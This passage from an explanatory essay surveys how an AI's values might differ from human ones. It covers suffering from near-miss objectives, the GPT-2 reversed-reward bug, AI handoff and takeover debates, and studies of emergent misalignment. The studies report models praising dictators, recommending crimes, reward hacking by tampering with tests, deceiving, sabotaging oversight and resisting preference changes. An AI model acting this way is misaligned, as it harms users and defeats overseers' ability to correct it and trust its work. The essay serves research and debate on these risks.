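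The AI uses the rest, and its part could have negative value. Suppose people fill their billionth of the resources with happy lives, while the AI spends a millionth of its share on lives that are each as bad as a happy life is good. The suffering would then be a thousand times as large as the happiness.

### Near misses

A paperclip maximiser places no value on creating people. An AI with an objective about people or minds will probably create a great many of them, and their lives may be bad if the objective is slightly wrong. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss, meaning that it falls just short of success. He suggests that many near misses could produce much more suffering than a paperclip maximiser would.

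He gives two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises what it should maximise and, by definition, brings about the worst outcome within its reach. In the other, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it makes suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in the first case, because the suffering is accidental and nothing is working to increase it.

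A future of badly made minds could be worse than an empty universe even if most experience in it were good. If suffering counts four times as heavily as equally intense happiness, the lower end of MacAskill's range, the total becomes negative once more than a fifth of all experience is suffering, assuming good and bad experiences are equally intense on average. At a weight of ten, the threshold falls to an eleventh.

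The reversed sign is much less likely, but its outcome is so extreme that even a small probability matters. Tomasik supposes that, by default, the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI designed to minimise suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with a reversed sign would create the rest. If the sign flips more than about once in a million attempts, building the AI does more harm than good by the standard of people who oppose suffering. By the same calculation, an objective that mentions only happiness is less risky. Reversed, it would eliminate happiness, which is also rare compared with what is possible, and it would give the AI no reason to create pain. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He thinks concern for suffering is probably good on the whole, but is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly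 into an AI's objective.

People make sign errors too. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's computer staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. One of them replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

### The night GPT-2 learned to write the worst text it could

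OpenAI researchers made a similar mistake in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. The rewards came from a reward model trained on human raters' choices, and a second term in the calculation kept GPT-2 close to ordinary English. While tidying up the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

A reversed reward would usually have produced nonsense, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the second term, so the model kept writing fluent English while it sought the lowest possible ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

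The raters' careful work made the result worse, because each low rating for explicit text gave the system more precise information about what to produce. A model that had learned nothing about their preferences would have written ordinary prose, some of it dull and a little of it offensive. Tomasik describes this pattern, in which an AI must learn what people value before it can reliably do the opposite.

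The incident also shows how easily people can correct such an error when the system has no power to resist. The researchers fixed the bug and retrained the model, and the worst harm was that people had to read unpleasant text. An error this blatant would be hard to miss in a monitored system. Tomasik suggests safeguards such as having independent teams specify the same objective and compare the results. However, a reversal might not always come from a coding error, since later experiments found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious more generally.

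### Suffering as a by-product

The near-miss argument treats an indifferent AI as a safe baseline, with an outcome close to an empty universe. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give reasons to doubt this. Pain probably evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of worker robots or smaller software agents might build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them work. Human employers have some sympathy for their workers and some fear of what those workers might do. An AI with no rivals might have neither, so it would have no reason to avoid the suffering, even if the alternative were only slightly less efficient.

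How much suffering this would involve depends on what kinds of system can suffer. If suffering requires something as complex as a sense of self, an efficient AI might seldom produce it. If very simple processes can suffer, an AI might produce an enormous amount even if none of its goals concerned minds. Nobody knows which is true. An AI might also run detailed simulations of people or animals to make predictions, and a paperclip maximiser would not care whether they suffered.

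An AI that closely matched people's values could also overlook this suffering. If its makers cared only about human beings, it might protect every human while ignoring the pain of its own software agents. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with present values could lock in present moral failings. The future could then be far worse than nothing by an impartial standard, even if people who ignored such suffering saw nothing wrong with it.

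### Does a closer match lead to a better outcome?

Suppose an AI's objective can include a wish for many minds to exist, a wish for lives to go well, both or neither.

| Wants many minds | Wants lives to go well | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Much like an empty universe, apart from suffering as a by-product |
| No | Yes | Good lives for those who already exist, and few new ones |
| Yes | No | Vast numbers of minds, whose lives may be good or terrible |
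| Yes | Yes | Vast numbers of good lives |

An AI that shares only the human wish for many minds to exist is closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser, but the future it creates may be much worse. If the average life is bad, more lives make the total worse. An AI that shared only the wish for lives to go well would improve the outcome. Whether a closer match helps therefore depends on which part of human values the AI shares.

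The railway AI in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* is a simpler example of the same problem. It got only one setting wrong and ended with a value of zero, while an AI that had no information about people's wishes and picked a setting at random would have averaged 0.5.

Tomasik pictures the risk of near misses as a curve. With no alignment research, developers would build something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk would be close to zero because nobody had aimed at human values. With perfect research, the risk would be zero. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research would increase the risk before the peak and reduce it afterwards. Nobody has measured the curve, and it covers only one source of suffering.

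There are good reasons to expect a closer match to help more often than it harms. The AI that made depressed minds might understand enough about human values to avoid making people in the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid this. Near misses might also distort an AI's idea of a mind so badly that it created fewer beings able to suffer. For these reasons, Tomasik does not claim that near misses are worse overall. People who care about happiness as well as suffering also stand to gain a great deal from successful alignment, and they would lose that gain if they avoided near misses by keeping AI indifferent to human values.

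A closer match may also make mistakes easier to repair. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's willingness to let people change it matters much more in practice than having the right list of values, although they expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable.

Value probably rises overall as mismatch shrinks, but with dips, and their depth depends heavily on how much weight one gives to suffering. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses would achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole. They could follow this suggestion without knowing where the dips are.

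## Whether other humans' values, or longer reflection, would do better

People have different values, and Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) why those differences should be any safer than the differences between people and AIs. The "atheism" in the title means not trusting anyone else to steer the future.

The argument that strong optimisation makes small errors in values ruinous is not specific to AI. It relies on extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of familiar correlations at the extremes, and nobody has shown how different two sets of values must be before this happens. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but that may not be enough to prevent it. Some of Carlsmith's friends are drawn to two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined: a superb experience repeated forever and a life of false experiences. If they still felt this way on reflection, Yudkowsky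 would have to regard them as close to paperclip maximisers.

On the strictest version of this view, a person can't trust even her own later self. Reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly, so her only hope is to seize control of the universe before that happens. Carlsmith does not believe this, and thinks that many people, given total power, would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. But anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to say which step of the argument is wrong, and the answer may also weaken the case against trusting AIs.

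### What each way out implies for AI

The usual answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AIs to go astray. He argues that people and AIs can correct false beliefs when their predictions fail, but nothing corrects goals in the same way, so an AI that resolves the conflicts among its goals could end up with almost any goals. The same argument applies to people, because they also have to resolve conflicts among their goals.

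There are other answers, and most of them would apply to some AIs as well.

| Why other people's values might be safe | What follows for AI |
|---|---|
| Reason or moral truth leads everyone to the same values | AIs that reflect, and act on the results, would reach them too |
| People converge because they start out alike | An AI would need a similar starting point |
| People would optimise only mildly | An AI that optimised mildly would also be safer |
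| Modest resources satisfy most selfish wants, leaving the rest for wider concerns | Developers could try to give AIs wants that are as easily satisfied |
| Small differences in values do little harm | An AI with slightly wrong values would do little harm either |
| No single person gets total power | AIs could live under the same limits, if people kept enough power to enforce them |

Only the second row favours people over AIs as such. An AI's values could still differ from any person's far more than two people's values differ from each other, so people might be safe in a future optimised for another person's values but not in one optimised for an AI's. Even then, being human would only be a reason to expect a smaller difference, not a guarantee of good values.

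### Two kinds of utilitarian

Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about much in ordinary life. Both want to cure painful diseases, and Carlsmith notes that they think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

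Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. On one stretch of the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, all the trains go to the same stations, so a passenger can catch any of them. Further on, the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories similarly agree on familiar cases, partly because people designed them to fit those cases, but can diverge widely on unfamiliar ones.

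The damage in this example is unequal, though. An empty universe is worth nothing to a classical utilitarian, but a strict negative utilitarian has no objection to a universe of perfect bliss, because it contains no suffering. The negative utilitarian would object only if some of the lives were bad. Suppose there are a trillion lives, and one in a million is as bad as the others are good. The classical utilitarian loses two millionths of the ideal total, while the negative utilitarian gets a million terrible lives instead of none. A promise to prevent the bad lives might therefore settle most of the disagreement.

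Even people who share a moral theory may not value each other's ideal futures. Carlsmith wonders whether classical utilitarians would split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, each seeing the universes the others would create as a waste.

### Many agents instead of one

People have never needed identical values to live together, because checks and balances have kept them from depending on how their neighbours would use total power. Carlsmith suggests that the danger from AI is partly a balance-of-power problem. If so, a world with many AIs might seem safer than a world with one.

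A compromise among AIs with different values might still produce a bad world. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants thumb-tacks, they could compromise on a universe filled with all three. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need some real power, at least enough to protect themselves. Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so much stronger than people that people would have nothing to offer in a trade and no way to defend themselves.

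Suppose ten agents divide the universe equally and only one shares your values. That agent gets a tenth of everything for certain. If instead one of the ten takes everything, and each is equally likely to do so, the agent who shares your values has a one-in-ten chance of getting it all. These outcomes are equally good if value is proportional to resources. Dividing the universe is better if the first resources matter more than later ones, or if the agents trade.

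One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the argument for fearing powerful agents with different values would also apply to new human beings, since each one reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet a world of 8 billion people is probably no worse for its inhabitants than a world of 800 million. The reader doubted that 80 billion human-level agents would be worse, even if nine tenths of them were AIs, but accepted that the comparison would not hold if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against people. This is a good objection to the idea that every additional mind with different values is a threat. But population growth benefits people partly because the newcomers are about as powerful as existing people and have reasons to trade and obey the law.

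### How narrow the target is

Even a future that people control might fall far short of the best one. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least 50 per cent. They argue that few futures would be even mostly great unless people made a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes.

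They illustrate the stakes with a simple calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that the futures in which it succeeds are worth on average a tenth of the best. Extinction and similar catastrophes then account for a loss of 20 per cent of the possible value, and the shortfall in surviving futures for another 72 per cent, leaving 8 per cent. Eliminating the catastrophes would raise this to 10 per cent, while perfecting the surviving futures would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The starting figures are assumptions, but they show that human-run and AI-run futures may differ little in value when measured against the best feasible future.

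Whether the surviving futures would fall so far short depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if it counts few of the likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. They think most plausible views are fussy, though the reasons differ from view to view.

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the universe can be. The most plausible version makes value proportional to resources. By one estimate, humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of the possible value. Settling every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

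A bounded view, which sets a ceiling on value, works in practice like an unbounded one if the ceiling applies to the whole universe. The universe may contain countless other civilisations, so humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total, and over that small range value rises almost in a straight line. Such a view therefore may not make a good future easier to reach.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it totals them separately, with a ceiling on each, and one happy star system gets halfway to the ceiling for good things. One miserable star system then gets halfway to the ceiling for bad things. A civilisation with 10²² stars would fail to be mostly great if one star system's worth of its resources went to misery.

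A mostly great future is easier to reach on a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But such a view implies, strangely, that a universe would be mostly great if it had a million galaxies of misery, exactly enough happiness to cancel them out, and one pleasant star system left over. If value has no floor, or a very low one, such views may also favour extinction to avoid a small risk of a terrible future.

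This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a tidy theory on which a good future is easy to reach, but a weaker reason for people to change their minds about particular futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitive. Their own test offers a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. By this test, anyone who would refuse the gamble can keep the easygoing view that a good future is easy to reach.

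Giving weight to several theories does not settle the question. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill divide their confidence equally among three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third. The average is 0.53, just over the threshold for a mostly great future. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and other ways of comparing them give very different results.

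### Whether reflection and trade could close the gap

A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet people build aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether future people would aim at the best outcomes and, if they disagreed, whether they could get most of what they wanted by trading. MacAskill had put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

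People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A person who cares only about pleasure and a person who cares about getting what she wants would both support better hospitals. Once everyone was healthy and rich, these two would start to want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

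Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, which might remove many disagreements. But some choices would remain that facts and logic do not settle, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters. Two classical utilitarians, for example, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Without moral facts to guide them, they would have little reason to pick the same answer from an astronomical number of possibilities.

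People might also decline to follow the conclusions of their own idealised reflection. For example, someone may suspect that after thinking about ethics for countless years she would no longer favour her partner over a stranger, but she will probably still buy her partner a birthday present.

Greater wealth might make people more altruistic, because selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than altruistic ones. So far the evidence is weak. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Some selfish wants may also never be satisfied, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

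Forethought's essay argues that, on reflection, either almost nobody would converge on the same values or humans, aliens and AIs would largely converge together. It considers these outcomes more plausible than the common view that humans would converge with one another while AIs and aliens would not. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one best future, and a force strong enough to do so, such as unusually good arguments for the right view, would probably work on other minds too. This reasoning is convincing for extreme optimisation, where tiny disagreements matter. It is less convincing for an ordinary good future, since people may agree enough to want one another to be free and happy even if an AI does not care.

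Trade between groups with different values is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some groups could share the same resources, for example by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise.

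The gains from bargaining are largest when people want different things. Two groups that each want all of space for the worship of a different god have little to offer each other, although their values look alike. An environmentalist would find it easier to bargain with either. Views that treat value as proportional to resources are also hard to reconcile, because each implies a different best use for every galaxy. A paperclip maximiser and a total utilitarian would have this problem. The maximiser could more easily satisfy people content with one galaxy, provided they had some bargaining power.

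Bargaining also invites threats. Someone indifferent to animals could extract resources from someone who cares about them by threatening to mistreat animals. On views that give suffering extra weight, the resulting suffering could outweigh much of the good even if people rarely carried out such threats. Trade also does nothing to promote values that none of the parties hold, so a concentration of power makes a mostly great future less likely.

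### Would a superintelligence find moral truth and follow it?

If there are objective moral truths, reflection might lead people and AIs to the same values. Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to become moral this way, and Dung replies to them in a paper in the journal *Analysis*. He mainly argues that a machine could know what is right without having any motive to do it. This argument answers some of theirs better than others.

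Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon note that people can ask whether their goals are sensible. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, and would see that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Since people revise their final goals, Dung has to explain why an AI would not. He suggests that its goal might be like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning, or that training might fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

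Peter Railton argues on empirical grounds that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, training a highly intelligent system would tend to give it moral abilities by default, and removing them would damage its intelligence. Dung's reply is less effective against this argument, because Railton accepts that an amoral superintelligence is possible and denies only that it is likely. The better evidence against Railton is that AI systems can become expert at pursuing almost any game score, though this may not hold for broader abilities.

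Olle Häggström relies on a link between sincere moral judgement and motivation. Dung notes that many philosophers accept only a weaker link, where moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Moral truth would not necessarily favour humans over AIs, either. Forethought's essay on convergence suggests that moral truth would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. They might learn it and not act on it, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't, or they might prefer not to find out. Dung says in a footnote that if humanity's extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might bring it about. That would still be a catastrophic loss by the standards of most people now alive.

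### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

If people would fail to find or follow the right values, perhaps they should let AIs do it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. He expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and able to decide faster.

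He distinguishes three kinds of future. In an optimal world, someone optimises for the right values. In a compromise world, the optimisation follows a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, people and AIs carry on as they do now. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. A successful handoff would probably produce an optimal world if moral realism is true and a compromise world if it isn't.

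The argument depends heavily on these guesses. Suppose that an unguided world is worth exactly 1, a compromise 10, an optimal world 100 and a failed handoff 0. Handing over would then have a higher expected value than keeping control even with an 89 per cent chance of failure if realism is false, or a 98 per cent chance if it is true. Hardly anyone would accept those odds, and Adelstein would not either. He wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. He expects people to be able to wait for both.

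The value of a compromise is also uncertain. He imagines AIs deciding as a parliament would, with seats for each moral view in proportion to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. Total utilitarians might have half the seats, while a fifth might go to people who think a new life is good only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. He estimates that the second group's ideal world could be worth about 1 per cent of the maximum to total utilitarians. The total utilitarians' ideal world, full of lives just worth living, could be worse than nothing to the second group, so dividing the galaxies between them would not satisfy both.

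A harder problem is telling whether an AI is good at ethics. Adelstein says that giving people a veto over wiser AIs would be like giving an amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But Carlsen's skill shows in the games he wins, while there is no agreed way to measure skill in moral philosophy. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein accepts that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he thinks success is reasonably likely. On Forethought's podcast, he and Moorhouse discussed having AIs design tests of philosophical skill and checking whether AIs with different training agreed. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires. If people rejected every answer that seemed weird to them, they might also train AIs to give mediocre answers.

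Many people object to handoff because it would take decisions away from humans, even if the results were good. Adelstein replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings. He adds that people could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. This works as a reply to people who value self-government as a means to good decisions, but those who value it for its own sake would still lose something they value, even if every decision improved.

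The dispute became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash among the heads of AI companies over whether humans should willingly step aside. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the idea the same day. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) objected that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cited her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support a handover, and described the idea as extremely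 unpopular with the public.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

A handoff would be voluntary, but humans could also lose control by force. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson compares takeover by humans with takeover by AI and leans towards the view in the title. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. Davidson therefore expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would.

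But people who take over the world are not a random sample of humans, and AIs that do so may not be a random sample of AIs. Davidson is less certain about AI values than about human ones, which matters if only the worst of each group would seize power. Suppose that human values average 0 on some scale of goodness with a standard deviation of 1, that AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that only agents below −2 try to take over. The AIs are better on average, but those that try to take over average about −3.6, compared with −2.4 for the humans who try.

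Davidson then questions the assumption behind this kind of comparison, suggesting that whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI could want a good future and still take over because training had failed to teach it restraint. The worst humans might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes.

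He admits that his optimism comes from systems trained largely to be helpful, harmless and honest. If most training consists of completing tasks for automatic rewards, an AI may mainly want to solve problems and use resources efficiently, and so could waste much of the future without being cruel.

One LessWrong reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought its argument was correct only if alignment is easy, and expected a shift towards rewarding results to make alignment much harder. Another objected that trained systems often acquire goals their designers did not intend, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, which almost no competent human wants.

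A third reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed soldiers and subjects, whereas a dictator with advanced AI could replace everyone he disliked. The answer was that even a terrible dictatorship with human survivors might improve, while extinction is final. That is a strong reason to prefer the dictator, but a weaker one if the same technology lets him make his rule permanent.

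## What kind of mismatch present AI systems show

Whether an AI takeover would be better or worse than a human one depends on the AI's goals. A misaligned AI could have arbitrary goals that nobody shares, human-like goals with errors in them, or goals opposed to ours. These value mismatches would lead to very different futures.

| Kind of aim | Example | Likely result if the AI controlled everything |
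|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | The highest possible score on a test | Much like an empty universe, apart from suffering as a by-product |
| Human-like, with errors | Everyone's welfare, but with some people counting ten times as much as others | Anything from a very good future to a near miss that is worse than nothing |
| Opposed | People's misery | Far worse than nothing |

Present systems offer some evidence about which kind is likely, because future systems may come from similar training.

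### What a model learns from human writing

A language model is first trained to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Some people infer that even a badly aligned AI would have preferences resembling human ones. They expect it to form its preferences largely from the ideas in that text about what is worth having. It might want things that seem odd to us, but it would be unlikely to want only paperclips. Whether satisfying its preferences would be good in itself is a separate question.

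The usual reply is that understanding a human concept is different from pursuing what it describes. To predict text well, a model has to predict what a torturer would say as well as what a nurse would say, and learning to do so does not favor the nurse's values over the torturer's. Later training has more influence on which characters in the text a model acts like, and developers can get that training wrong.

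Human writing contains many villains, so the premise is a better argument against AI systems having arbitrary aims than against their having aims opposed to human ones. The argument also becomes weaker if developers rely less on human text and more on automatic scores for completed tasks, as Davidson feared they might.

### Preferences between outcomes

If the premise is right, a model's choices should form a coherent pattern and look broadly human even where nobody trained them directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

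They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it picks the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

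A set of preferences is incoherent if it contains a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value they gave its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

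Similarity between models is better evidence of which kind of mismatch they have than coherence within one model, because a paperclip maximiser would also be perfectly coherent. The preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew, whereas arbitrary aims would have no reason to coincide. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converged because their training data overlapped, as one would expect from the human-data premise. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also showed a pattern that economists often find in humans. In its choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the value it placed on a delayed reward fell steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grew.

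But models that resemble one another don't necessarily resemble the public. Most models clustered closely together on 150 American policy proposals, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of left-leaning bias. They compared the models with politicians whose views they had simulated using another language model, so the comparison depends on how accurate the simulation was.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many separate choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. This looks like the second kind of mismatch, because GPT-4o's choices treat lives and welfare as valuable but weigh them in ways that few people would defend.

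An error of this kind can hide in the shape of a preference as well as in its weights. To calculate the exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives or other goods. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. An agent choosing between saving ten people and saving twenty would still save the twenty, so the flaw would be invisible. But if it weighed gambles by their average utility, it would rather save 1,000 people for certain than accept an even chance of saving 1 person or 900,000. The gamble would save 450 times as many people on average. The curves often fitted the models' answers very well, though nobody knows whether they would still fit for numbers far outside those tested.

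Other findings concern whether people could correct such errors. Larger models tended to disfavour outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. They were also more averse than smaller models to having their own preferences reversed, especially strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues do not think this shows that present models resist such changes. The researchers shifted one model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

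The study covers only stated preferences, and a model that picks "A" in a hypothetical case may not act on that preference when doing a task. The models are also several generations old. Even a perfect record of their preferences over 500 outcomes would not show which of all possible outcomes they would rank first, and that matters most under strong optimisation.

### From bad code to bad character

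Evidence for opposed aims comes mostly from an accidental discovery. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

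The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), an independent researcher, notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the insecure training code as material for a computer security course, which suggested that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code rather than the code itself.

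Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found that broad misalignment can arise without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when a user needed cash quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

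The same thing happened when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it bad examples. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information about how a malicious assistant would behave than a written example does. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training might be drawing on something already present in the model.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find which features became more active in GPT-4o after the bad training. They named one of the most important the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

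Nadaf looked for a similar structure in a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, before giving it any bad training. He had the model read identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped far more than they would by chance. Blocking this shared part of the activity during narrow training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

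Blocking the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which weakens the first of these results. Adding the activity to an untouched model is better evidence, since no bad training was involved. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs of an earlier origin in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The misalignment varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear.

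Nadaf's model did not reproduce the contrast that had made intent seem important. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the same code with an educational explanation. However, the first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misalignment when the explanation was missing. The effect of intent may depend on model size, or it may be weaker than the original experiment suggested.

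These studies support the human-data premise, though the result is unwelcome. The models took on a kind of character that is common in human writing rather than acquiring an alien goal, and that character's apparent aims are opposed to ours. Human data can therefore make an AI's values recognisable without making them good.

But the models probably had no lasting wish to harm anyone. Their answers read like someone playing a villain, and they misbehaved on some questions while answering others normally. An agent that wanted people to suffer would have reason to hide this and wait for a better opportunity, but most of these tests examine single answers, which offer no such opportunity. The misalignment was also easy to undo. After training on insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by training the model on 200 harmless examples.

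A far more capable system might hide the problem or resist such training. The experiments cannot show whether a villainous persona in such a system would be a temporary role or a stable set of goals. They also used deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues used bad answers from real people instead, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start.

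### Cheating that spreads

Ordinary training can also unintentionally reward bad behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. It resembles overoptimisation against a reward model, but the main concern here is how the model learns to behave in other situations.

Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but did not make it broadly malicious. A November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, led by Monte MacDiarmid, had a more worrying result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the study found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions, which standard alignment training only partly removed. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned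 on tasks where it had to act on its own.

The Anthropic researchers prevented the wider misbehaviour by adding documents, similar to those in the model's early training, that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad. This fits the persona explanation. A model that has learned to associate cheating with villains may become more like a villain when training rewards it for cheating, while a model without that association may learn only to cheat.

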